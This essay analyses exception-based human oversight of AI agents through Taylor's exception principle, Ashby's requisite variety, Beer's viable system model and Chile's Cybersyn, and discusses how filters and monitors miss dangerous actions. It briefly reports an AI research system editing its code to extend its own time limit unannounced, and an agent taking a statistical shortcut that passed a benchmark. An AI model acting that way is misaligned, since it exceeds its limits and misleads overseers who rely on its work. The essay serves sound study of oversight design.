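# Requisite variety and the limits of exception-based human oversight of AI

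## What exception-based oversight is

Exception-based oversight is a way of supervising an AI system in which the system acts alone in ordinary cases and a person sees only the unusual or risky ones. It is attractive because one person can supervise far more work than anyone could read. Its limits can be understood through cybernetics, the study of control in machines, living things and organisations. In that field, W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety states that the number of different responses a controller has limits what it can hold steady. The practice is older than cybernetics, and its best-known early statement comes from factory management.

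### Taylor's exception principle

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1903), in *Shop Management*, described a manager "fairly swamped at his desk with an ocean of letters and reports". He initials or stamps each one, believing this keeps him in close touch with the business. Under what Taylor called the exception principle, the manager receives only condensed reports that compare results. An assistant goes through these first and points out every departure from past averages or from the standard, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see how things stand in a few minutes, and has the rest of the day for broad policy and for studying "the character and fitness of the important men under him".

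The principle saves attention because the amount the manager has to read grows with the number of departures from the standard rather than the volume of business. This is safe only if results that meet the standard need no second look and the assistant reliably spots those that don't meet it. Taylor cared a great deal about standards, and just before introducing the principle he complains of the enormous losses firms suffer by failing to maintain them for small details.

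Oversight of AI borrows the principle but differs from Taylor's version in two ways. Taylor's manager had a summary of the whole business with the exceptions marked on it, whereas a person who oversees an AI system by exception may see only the marked cases. Taylor's reports also compared results already achieved, so work could continue while the manager read them. When an AI system stops to wait for permission, it is idle until someone answers, which gives its owner a reason to want a quick answer.

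### The terms

Most current interest concerns AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A user gives the agent a goal, and the agent plans and carries out the work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, points out that the user thereby hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides which procedure to follow.

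An exception is a case outside the rules or limits within which the system may act alone. Escalation means passing an exception to a person, or to a higher level, for a decision. The filter determines which cases to escalate, and it can be a written rule, a model, or the agent's own judgement. The reviewer is the person who decides the escalated cases, and an AI that does this is an AI reviewer.

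Developers and users can both move the limits, because the technology does not fix them. The 2025 essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, arguing that developers can choose how much of it an agent has even when the agent's capabilities and surroundings stay the same. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes standing permissions that users can grant for routine tasks they trust Claude to handle. Each permission turns a class of exceptions into ordinary cases.

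A filter can miss a dangerous case or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a day, of which 20 are dangerous, and the filter flags 200 actions, of which 15 are dangerous. The filter serves its purpose by cutting the reviewer's reading from 10,000 cases to 200, but 185 of those are false alarms, and 5 dangerous actions get through. A stricter setting would catch some of those 5 but raise more false alarms. The reviewer sees every false alarm but none of the misses, and so can't tell a day with five misses from a day with none.

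### Three routes to a person

In the most familiar arrangement, a rule or a model stops an action before it happens. Passi and Singh note that builders often let users require permission before an agent uses a tool, deletes a file or takes another consequential action. The agent then shows a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve one proposed action, and waits. Such a rule is predictable but covers only the actions its writer thought of. A model can also judge actions that nobody listed, though its errors are harder to foresee. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that gives final approval of actions at the boundary to a separate reviewer agent, so a person need not see the case.

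The agent can also stop on its own to ask the user something. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The agent stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to ask for missing credentials or access in 12%. Only 11% of the stops were requests for approval before an action. Most apparent escalations therefore happen because the agent lacks information. They are useful to the user but provide little evidence of whether the agent would stop before doing something harmful.

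Some evidence suggests that these stops are more common on harder tasks. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A more serious problem is that the system being supervised also decides what to bring to a person's attention. Passi and Singh describe a test by Sakana AI of its AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. When experiments ran past the testers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. It did not treat this as something to raise with a person, though a person would have wanted to know.

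The remaining route is a monitor, a program or model that reads the record of what an agent has done and flags suspicious activity afterwards. The agent never has to wait, but the reviewer can act on the flag in time only if it comes within the reversibility window, the period in which someone can still stop or undo the action. After that, the reviewer can only learn from the case.

How much a monitor catches depends heavily on which record it reads. In one laboratory task that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The proper method was to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single heavily labelled fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the answer fell within the benchmark's tolerance and counted as correct. The researchers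 found the fault only when they went through the agent's steps. A monitor that checked only results would have passed this run, and would have kept passing runs like it as long as their answers fell within the tolerance.

### Approving everything, or sampling

The alternative is to have a person approve every action, as Claude Code's default settings require. Without a filter, only the reviewer can miss a dangerous case, but the number of actions makes reviewing them all difficult. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to grant more independence. Passi and Singh point out that agents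 lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action. Many users of coding agents switch to automatic approval as they gain experience.

With sampling, the reviewer instead reads a random selection of actions, whether or not anything seems wrong with them. This is a poor way to catch rare dangers. In the illustration above, 200 actions drawn at random from the 10,000 would contain on average 0.4 dangerous ones, while the 200 that the filter flagged contained 15. But sampling also covers the cases that the filter let through, so the reviewer can estimate how many dangerous actions it missed, which is impossible from the flagged cases alone. That estimate takes a lot of reading when misses are rare. With 5 dangerous actions among the 9,800 that the filter passed, the reviewer would have to read 1,960 of them to expect to find one. A sensible operator would therefore use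 sampling to check the filter and would not rely on it to stop dangerous actions.

### One case from start to finish

Suppose a retailer tells an agent to speed up a slow web application. The agent concludes that an old table in the live database is causing the slowdown and proposes to delete it. The table looks unused, but the accounts department reads it once a quarter to settle refunds.

In this case, the first thing that can go wrong is the agent's description of its proposed action. If the agent mislabels the step as "remove unused data", everyone downstream starts from a false description. This can happen without bad intent if the agent misreads the situation and reports what it believes.

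Suppose the retailer's filter has a rule that holds every deletion in the live database. The rule catches an agent that deletes a table, but not one that overwrites the table's contents, unless whoever wrote the rule thought of that too. It also holds dozens of harmless deletions of temporary files, which go to the same reviewer.

The case then enters a queue. While it waits, the application stays slow and the agent may sit idle, so the retailer has an incentive to hurry the reviewer or loosen the rule. If the retailer had relied on a monitor instead, the deletion would already have happened, and the wait would use up part of the reversibility window. If backups are kept for one day and the case waits for two, even a correct decision comes too late to restore the table.

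A reviewer who opens a case may not be able to judge it. Passi and Singh hold that a person can intervene effectively only with adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient sight of what it is doing and meaningful control over it. A prompt that reads "delete table?" provides almost none of this, but the full record may be too long to read. They cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A reviewer with dozens of cases waiting will not read that much for each, and may well approve the deletion after reading only the prompt.

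The last step is intervention. If the reviewer refuses, the refusal has to reach the agent, and the agent has to abide by it and not seek the same result another way. If the work was half done, someone has to return the database to a safe state. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Passi and Singh warn that people who hold formal responsibility for a system without real power over it become "moral crumple zones", better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

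These stages work in series, so a dangerous action goes ahead if any one of them fails. If the filter catches 90% of dangerous cases, 90% of those reach a reviewer in time, the reviewer judges 90% of those correctly, and 95% of the resulting interventions work, then the process stops only about 69% of dangerous actions. Improving one stage alone can also make the whole process worse. For example, a filter that catches more dangerous cases will usually flag more harmless ones too, which lengthens the queue and leaves the reviewer less time for each case.

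### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to turn human oversight into a legal duty. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page covers what the Act calls high-risk systems. Providers must design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to:

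- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* describes the companion duty in Article 26(2), which requires organisations using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

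None of this is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification and certain uses in the administration of justice. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the Union's existing product legislation. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

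Article 14 neither requires nor rules out exception-based oversight. It lists what an overseer must be able to do, and an organisation could try to meet those requirements with permission prompts, a monitor, or a person at a screen all day. The article does not limit how many systems or cases one person may oversee, or set a minimum time for considering each. Yet an overseer who can interpret and override one output an hour may be unable to do either for a thousand an hour, or for outputs from a field they have never worked in. Can an arrangement that sends only the exceptions to a person keep up as AI systems act faster and in more fields?

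## The law of requisite variety

Ashby (1956) proved the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by counting the entries in a table. He was then director of research at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester, and wanted principles for treating patients whose illnesses were too complicated to analyse one factor at a time. The proof needs only elementary algebra, but it depends on a premise about the table that popular versions of the law leave out.

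### Regulators, disturbances and outcomes

The theory concerns essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to live or an industrial plant to run properly. A disturbance is an event that would push them outside those limits without a response. A regulator is whatever selects the response, and the outcome is the state that the disturbance and response together produce. In a laboratory water bath that has to stay between 36 and 37°C, the temperature is the essential variable. Cold flasks, draughts and sunlight are disturbances, and the thermostat and heater form the regulator. The theory takes the limits as given, whether or not they are well chosen.

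Variety is the number of distinguishable elements in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, in bits. Eight possible disturbances have a variety of eight, or three bits. Variety depends on which differences the observer can detect and chooses to count. A thermometer marked in tenths of a degree has more possible readings than one marked in whole degrees.

A good regulator stops the variety in disturbances from reaching what it regulates. Ashby imagines choosing between two water baths after testing each for a day against similar disturbances, such as cold flasks put into the water. The poor bath's temperature record rises and falls with the disturbances, while the good bath's is so flat that nobody could tell from it when the flasks went in. Similarly, passengers on a plane with a good automatic pilot cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty.

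### The game and the count

To find out how far regulation can go, Ashby set it up as a game between two players. D, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. The table stands for the outside world, which R has to take as it is. Here is a small example with six disturbances and two responses:

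| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |

If R answers α every time, all six outcomes occur. R does better by answering α to disturbances 1, 3 and 5 and β to disturbances 2, 4 and 6, which leaves only a, c and e. No strategy can leave fewer than three outcomes, because each outcome appears at most once in a column. With two columns, one outcome can cover at most two rows, so covering six rows takes at least three.

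The same count works for any table of this kind. With r rows and c columns, one outcome can cover at most c rows, so at least r/c outcomes remain, rounded up. Ashby's example has nine rows and three columns, so at least three outcomes remain. Doubling the number of responses can at best halve the variety of outcomes. The slogan "only variety can destroy variety" means that, for a given set of disturbances, only more responses can lower this minimum.

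R cannot always reach this floor, because a regulator needs the right responses as well as enough of them. If the β column above held six new outcomes, g to l, R would still have two responses but would face six outcomes whatever it did.

R seldom has to reduce the outcomes to one; it only has to keep them all acceptable. If m outcomes are acceptable, R needs at least r/m responses. In the table above, two responses are enough if a, c and e are all acceptable, but R needs at least six if only a is acceptable. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that all differ in exposure and distance. The camera needs at least twenty settings for every negative to be equally sharp and dense.

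### The premise about repeated outcomes

The result rests on four premises:

- The disturbances, responses and outcomes form sets whose members an observer can tell apart and count.
- R gives exactly one response to each disturbance, and knows the disturbance before responding.
- Every disturbance in the count occurs sooner or later.
- If R keeps to one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so no column of the table contains the same outcome twice.

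Letting R know the disturbance beforehand is generous. A regulator that sees it late or dimly has fewer strategies open to it, so the floor applies to that regulator too. The ban on repeated outcomes is much more restrictive. Ashby introduced it deliberately, to exclude tables that make R's game too easy to be interesting. In a table like this one, R has a much easier time:

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β |
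|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | a | c |
| 3 | a | d |
| 4 | a | e |
| 5 | b | a |

Suppose the target outcome is a. Response α produces it for the first four disturbances, so R needs a different response, β, only for the fifth. Two responses therefore reduce five disturbances to a single outcome, whereas under the r/c rule there would be at least three. A stop button relies on the same kind of repetition, since halting a machine has the same result whatever it was about to do.

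Ashby extended the count to allow for repeated outcomes within a column. If an outcome can occur up to k times in a column, it can cover up to k × c rows, and the minimum number of distinct outcomes falls to r/(k × c). With six disturbances, two responses and k equal to three, the minimum is one, so two responses might achieve perfect regulation.

*From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) notes that the law's proof assumes each state of the environment must be matched by a different state of the system. But a microscopic difference in the environment may need no separate response from a large control system, and a strong enough force may defeat every response the system has. Counting responses misses both facts. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls the way of counting disturbances the key assumption that must hold before the law can be applied to the real world. Anyone applying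 the law therefore has to find out first which disturbances need different responses.

### The law in bits

With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. If V stands for variety in bits and O for the outcomes, the law is:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Six disturbances have a variety of 2.58 bits and two responses have 1 bit, so the outcomes must have a variety of at least 1.58 bits, or log₂ 3. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, this minimum falls by log₂ k bits.

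Counting treats a daily disturbance and a once-in-a-century one alike. Ashby therefore gave another version based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from the work of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory. To calculate the entropy H of a variable, one multiplies the probability of each of its states by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If all the states are equally likely, the entropy equals the variety in bits. If some are more common than others, it is lower. The law then becomes:

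H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R given D) − H(R)

Here H(E) is the uncertainty about the essential variables, and so about the outcome, and H(D) is the uncertainty about the disturbance. H(R) is the uncertainty about the response when the disturbance is unknown, and H(R given D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known.

The proof expresses the ban on repeated outcomes as the premise that H(E given R) ≥ H(D given R), meaning that once we know the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The total uncertainty about D and R is the same whichever we learn first, so H(D) + H(R given D) = H(R) + H(D given R). By the premise, the right-hand side is no greater than H(R) + H(E given R), which is the joint uncertainty about R and E and so cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law.

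The difference between H(R) and H(R given D) measures how far the responses depend on the disturbance, and only this dependence lowers the floor. Suppose the six disturbances in the first table are equally likely. A regulator that always follows the best strategy has an H(R) of 1 bit and an H(R given D) of zero, so the floor is 1.58 bits. If it chooses between the same responses by tossing a coin, they are just as varied, but H(R given D) is also 1 bit, and the floor is 2.58 bits, the same as with no regulation. If it picks the right response nine times in ten, the floor is 2.05 bits.

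Entropy also gives little weight to rare events. If one disturbance made up 95% of cases and five others 1% each, H(D) would be only 0.40 bits, even if any of those five could be fatal. Neither version of the law measures how bad an outcome is.

Buffering enters as a constant, K. Suppose that, once we know the response, the outcome can be up to K bits less uncertain than the disturbance. For a regulator that always gives the same response to the same disturbance, the law becomes:

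H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) − K

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a Principia Cybernetica Web reference page by F. Heylighen and C. Joslyn, attributes K to buffering, the passive absorption of disturbances. Ashby's examples of passive defence include a tortoise's shell, a tree's bark and a seal's blubber. The shell leaves the tortoise unhurt by many different blows and bites, without the tortoise having to choose a response. In the table, this is a column with the same good outcome in nearly every row. Ashby contrasts passive defence with a fencer without armour, who has to watch for each thrust and parry it.

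### Shannon's correction channel

In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), Ashby recalls finding the law before he saw its connection with Shannon's tenth theorem, which concerns messages corrupted by noise. Suppose a stream contains 0s and 1s in equal numbers, and 1% of them arrive wrong. The loss of information is 0.081 bits per symbol, much more than the error rate suggests, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. A second channel carrying corrections needs a capacity of at least 0.081 bits per symbol to make the remaining errors as rare as the receiver likes.

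Ashby related the law to Shannon's theorem by treating the disturbance as noise and the regulator as the correction channel. The message is a constant signal because the aim is to keep the outcome steady. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) treats the law as a generalisation of the theorem, while *What is a Systems Approach?* treats it as a restatement. On either view, a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

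A shortage at either end of that channel limits regulation. A driver behind a rain-covered windscreen lacks information, while a helmsman with a stuck rudder cannot act on it. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general receives intelligence from ten signallers, who can each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter, or 576,000 bits a day in total. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Even with perfect intelligence, those orders would match less than 4% of the enemy's ten million bits. They could be enough only if many of the enemy's manoeuvres called for the same reply.

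### Sensing the cause or the error

In Ashby's game, the regulator R learns of the disturbance before there is any outcome. A mouse that sees a cat coming and reaches its hole before the cat strikes is a cause-controlled regulator of this kind. Such a regulator can in principle be perfect if it is fast enough. Some regulators gain time by getting information sooner. In Ashby's day, a port that heard by cable about a ship with a perishable cargo could prepare before the ship docked.

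A thermostat gets no information about a cold flask until the water starts to cool. It is therefore error-controlled, meaning that it responds only to changes in the variable it has to keep steady. Ashby showed that a regulator like this cannot be perfect. The steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information the temperature carries about the disturbances, and if the temperature never moved, the thermostat would have nothing to act on. In a single round of the game it achieves no regulation, because the outcome already exists by the time R responds.

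Error control works in practice because many things go wrong gradually. A land animal passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, so it can turn back towards water in time. The regulator uses information from small errors to prevent large ones. But if the first error is fatal or irreversible, that information comes too late. Some regulators respond both to errors and to signs that one is coming. Shivering, for example, can start when the body cools or at the sight of something that will bring cold.

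AI oversight uses both kinds of control. A permission prompt lets a reviewer act on the cause, whereas a monitor that flags completed actions is error-controlled. Regulation also depends on knowing what each response will do, a requirement that Conant and Ashby later developed into the good regulator theorem.

### Regulating very large systems

Ashby wanted to apply the law to brains, economies and ecosystems, which are far larger than anything that tries to regulate them. Ashby argued that the obstacle is their variety rather than their size itself, though a system with more parts usually has more variety. Each part adds uncertainty about the state of the whole and gives outside events another way to affect it. If the regulator's capacity is fixed, the law sets an absolute limit on what it can control, no matter how someone rearranges it internally. An ecologist may therefore have to choose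 between preventing outbreaks of a disease and stopping their spread, and a psychotherapist may have to decide which symptoms to neglect.

One way out of this difficulty is for the regulator's owner to accept a wider range of outcomes, which Ashby thought a somewhat trivial solution. Another is to increase the regulator's capacity. In the 1958 paper, Ashby suggested that a team of n people might have as much as n times the capacity of one person, but only if it is organised efficiently.

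Ashby was most interested in finding a constraint, a regularity that makes the variety of the disturbances smaller than it looks. Ten switches that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits. If they always move in two blocks of five, only four combinations occur, or 2 bits. A regulator that could not cope with 1,024 cases might manage four. Finding such a constraint is "the would-be regulator's only hope" when nobody can add capacity or lower the standard.

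Repetition is an especially useful constraint. Suppose a water bath is disturbed 400 times a year, but only by draughts, sunshine and cold objects. There are 3 to the power of 400 possible sequences, too many to plan for individually, but a regulator with the right response to each of the three disturbances will handle any sequence. Someone can therefore build the regulator once and leave it to work alone, as long as no fourth kind of disturbance occurs.

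A regulator can respond well many times in a row and still fail overall. Ashby pointed out that winning on one of three lottery tickets is a good result, but being acquitted at only one of three murder trials is not. If each disturbance could be fatal, the regulator has to succeed every time.

### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" with no general application. On this view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary cases, and engineers who rely on it may miss ways to design effective controllers. Dewhurst still accepted it as one strategy for certain control problems.

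Ashby had already granted much of this. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* presents the law as a statement about arrangements in a rectangular table. The law "owes nothing to experiment", much as no experiment is needed to show that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Ashby also thought the law's elementary forms were too obvious to need stating, and expected it to be useful mainly in systems too complicated for intuition. Most of mathematics is tautological in the same sense, but engineers can still use it to show that a proposed design will not work.

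The objection is stronger against careless uses of the law. If a regulator with too few responses keeps its outcomes steady, a defender can always say that K must have been larger than anyone thought. Used this way, the law is compatible with every possible result. To get a prediction from it, we have to estimate K separately, for example by holding the response fixed, letting the disturbances vary and counting the outcomes. This experiment might show that the premise about repeated outcomes fails badly.

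Ashby did not always take this trouble. He argues in the book that, by the law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he adds that the claim still needs testing. The figure follows only if no single order could produce the same result across many different situations, and much of a government's work is finding orders that do. Dewhurst's warning about missed options applies here too. A designer who thinks only of adding responses may never consider changing the table so that more disturbances lead to a harmless result, for example by fitting a shell.

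### The bacterium with two actions

On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn reject a popular version of the law, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Their counterexample is a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons. Its only two actions are to increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet it copes with a complex environment. They conclude that variety can fall on its own, without a matching response to each disturbance, and that the slogan "only variety can destroy variety" is therefore wrong.

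The example refutes the popular version, but that version leaves out K, which Ashby included. Ashby had also described this kind of search, which he called "hunt and stick". For example, a fly in a room with flypaper wanders at random until it lands on the paper and sticks. The paper reduces the number of loose flies to zero without responding to any of their movements. The method is easy to build and hard to damage, but slow and unpredictable. If a searcher has an even chance of finding its goal at each step, it takes two steps on average and sometimes many more.

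The figure of two actions is also misleading because the bacterium chooses between them repeatedly, and ten successive choices make 1,024 possible sequences. To reach food, the cell has to adjust its movements to its surroundings rather than choose at random. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021) measured how much information *Escherichia coli* uses to do this. The bacterium swims in straight runs broken by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. How quickly it gets information about the chemicals around it limits how fast it can climb towards a higher concentration, and with no information it cannot climb at all.

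*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) put that rate at about 0.01 bits per second in a gradient a centimetre long, or one bit every 100 seconds. The cells still climbed the gradient at close to the maximum speed that this much information allows. According to *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), the square of the climbing speed cannot exceed a constant multiple of the information rate, so doubling the maximum speed takes four times the information. The same paper identifies a regime in which noise in what the cell senses does not affect its progress, and gives this as a reason to reconsider what the cell's low information efficiency means.

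The bacterium is therefore subject to an information limit, but its task is undemanding. It has to detect only whether conditions are getting better or worse, and many different surroundings call for the same response. It can also tolerate some time moving in the wrong direction. Two actions would not be enough for a regulator that had to respond differently to each of a thousand disturbances and be right the first time in every case.

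## Exception reporting in management cybernetics and its critics

Late deliveries, broken machines and absent staff all need different responses, and no board of directors could choose every response. The British management consultant Stafford Beer (1926–2002) used Ashby's law to develop a way of designing organisations that face this problem. Like Taylor, Beer wanted senior managers to see only departures from the normal. He also wanted the units below them to solve most of their own problems, and he used time limits to decide when a problem should move up a level. Between 1971 and 1973, the Chilean government tried to supervise its nationalised industries this way.

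### Attenuation and amplification

Beer used the term "variety engineering" for matching a regulator to the disturbances it faces. In *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?*, Schwaninger and Ott (2023) describe its two main tools. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches a regulator, and amplification increases the variety of its responses. A company in a complicated market can attenuate by selling to only one group of customers, and amplify by improving its market research or enlarging its sales force.

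An exception report attenuates the variety reaching a manager, who reads a page of exceptions instead of every figure from every plant. Delegation amplifies the manager's own variety, because a manager whose forty foremen may act on their own judgement has far more responses available than one who has to approve everything. An exception-based system needs both, because filtering only hides disturbances from the manager, and somebody lower down still has to deal with them.

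Attenuation also discards information. For instance, a monthly average of output doesn't show that a machine breaks down every Friday. This does no harm if the manager would have responded the same way knowing about the breakdowns, but a manager who sees only the average can't tell whether that's true.

Sometimes it is easier to change the situation than to attenuate or amplify. Schwaninger and Ott give Beer's example of a factory that draws clean water from a river and discharges dirty water downstream. An inspector would have to watch for endless ways of breaking the rules. If the factory had to draw its water from below its own discharge, it would be the first to suffer from its pollution and would have good reason to prevent it. Schwaninger and Ott present this as an idealised solution that might not suit a real site.

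### The viable system model

Beer set out a complete design for an organisation in *Brain of the Firm* (1972, second edition 1981), taking the human nervous system as the pattern. The heart speeds up and slows down without conscious thought, and Beer held that the divisions of a company should likewise run themselves unless something went badly wrong. The design is known as the viable system model, where "viable" means able to survive in a changing environment. Pickering, in *The Cybernetic Brain*, a history of British cybernetics, explains its five parts:

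- System 1 consists of the units that do the work, such as a company's plants or subsidiaries.
- System 2 coordinates these units and damps conflicts between them, for example when each tries to hoard a scarce material.
- System 3 manages the units as a whole in the present.
- System 4 watches the outside world and plans for the future.
- System 5 sets policy.

The model is recursive, meaning every unit in System 1 is itself a viable system with the same five parts. A plant belongs to a company, which belongs to an industry, which belongs to a national economy. Each level deals with the problems it can and passes the rest up.

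Exception reporting can greatly reduce the number of disturbances that reach higher levels of management. Suppose ten plants each meet 200 disturbances a week and settle 95% of them. Only 100 of the 2,000 disturbances reach the level above, and if that level also settles 95%, only 5 go higher. But the load at each level is very sensitive to the share of disturbances settled below it. If the plants settled 80% instead of 95%, the level above would receive 400 a week, four times as many.

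Beer also paid attention to communication channels that organisation charts leave out. He had collected scores of cases in which the foremen of related departments kept each other informed, sometimes over tea or by telephone. Firms that automated such departments could cut this link without noticing, because no chart showed it. The computers that replaced the foremen exchanged only the information they were programmed to exchange.

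Later versions of the model include an audit channel, through which System 3 inspects the units directly. The channel covers units that have raised no alarm, so it serves the same purpose in an organisation as sampling does in the oversight of an AI system.

### The algedonic signal

Beer called his alarm an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. In the Chilean design, a plant whose figures went wrong would receive a warning that nobody else saw and an agreed time to fix the problem. If the figures had not recovered by then, the warning would go automatically to the enterprise that ran the plant. After further intervals without recovery, it would go to the sector committee, then to the branch of industry, and in principle to the minister.

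Beer made alarms escalate automatically because a manager might be "too cocksure, or too lazy, or too corrupt" to ask for help. He expected such alarms to be rare. One that reached the minister would be a disgrace, because four levels of management would have failed to deal with the problem.

The time limit determines how much freedom a unit has. If it is too short, superiors will interfere in matters the unit was about to settle. Beer recognised that the time limit could make the system oppressive, so his teams were to agree a recovery time for each indicator with the workers' committees that ran the plants.

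If the time limit is too long, help arrives late, and the delays add up across levels. Suppose a plant has five days to recover, its enterprise has three and the sector committee has two. The branch hears of the problem after ten days, plus the time it takes to collect and process the figures. That may be soon enough for a gradual decline in output, but not for damage that becomes permanent on the second day. The combined limits and delays have to fit within the reversibility window.

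### What the Chilean plants reported

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in November 1970 and began nationalising industry. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other private companies, as the historian Eden Medina recounts in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006). The companies were hard to manage because some government-appointed managers were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from another political party. Fernando Flores, a senior official at the state development agency CORFO, knew Beer's work and asked him for advice. Beer arrived in November 1971 and in eight days completed a plan for what became Project Cybersyn, short for "cybernetic synergy".

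Teams of engineers and operations researchers visited the plants, drew a flow chart of each one and chose the points worth measuring. These included stocks of raw materials and finished goods, and any process that might become a bottleneck. Beer also wanted to measure social unease, and settled on absenteeism as the best approximation available. He recalled that ten or a dozen indicators were enough for each plant, while Medina puts the number at about five.

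Each indicator combined three figures. Actuality was what the plant achieved that day, capability was what it could achieve with its existing resources, and potentiality was what it could achieve with further investment and fewer constraints. The computer stored capability and potentiality, so the plant had to send only actuality. Suppose a mill makes 400 tonnes, could make 500 now and could make 800 after improvements. Its productivity is 400/500, or 0.8, its latency is 500/800, or 0.625, and its overall performance is the product of the two, 0.5. Ratios like these allowed one program to monitor both cement and textiles without being tailored to either.

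Someone had to choose the indicators before any software could look for exceptions, and that choice itself drastically attenuated variety. Beer's plan gave the plants some say, since each could add any indicators it liked without revealing what they measured.

### How Cyberstride picked exceptions

A program called Cyberstride looked for exceptions. It first tested whether a new figure plausibly belonged with the about sixty earlier values the teams had collected for the same measure. It then calculated the three ratios and adjusted them, because ratios that cannot exceed one have lopsided distributions. Finally, a statistical filter classified each change as a passing error, a sudden step or a new trend, and became more sensitive whenever it detected a change. Beer planned to eventually discard figures that varied only by chance, because they had no further use.

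A filter that detects trends can give earlier warning than a fixed limit. Suppose a ratio normally stays near 0.80 and starts to fall by 0.01 a day. An alarm set at 0.70 would not sound until about the tenth day, whereas the filter might detect the decline within a few days. It could also filter out a single bad reading that would set off the fixed alarm.

This method was new, and Beer's consultants in London adopted it within a day of reading the paper that proposed it. Each series of figures needed separate tuning. In May 1972, dealing with eight series took a week because computer time was short. By July, the program was routinely processing thirty indicators, enough for about three plants at ten or so per plant. The plan had called for a program that could study tens of thousands of indicators a day.

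Even a perfect filter would have given its users little information. In the online notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi cites the writer Dan Davies's summary of Cyberstride's output as either "situation nominal" or "there's something up at the mill". A message with two possible values carries at most one bit. It could prompt an investigation, but managers and officials still had to find out from other sources whether the mill needed coal, spare parts or a settlement with its workers, and then find the solution themselves.

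### How much worked

Cybersyn had four components, which made very different progress before a military coup overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973:

| Component | Purpose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex links between firms and Santiago | The government used it regularly |
| Cyberstride | Detecting exceptions in daily figures | It ran from March 1972, but its results came too late for early warning |
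| Checo | Simulating the Chilean economy | It remained experimental |
| Operations room | Displaying information for decisions | A prototype worked from January 1973, but never went into operation |

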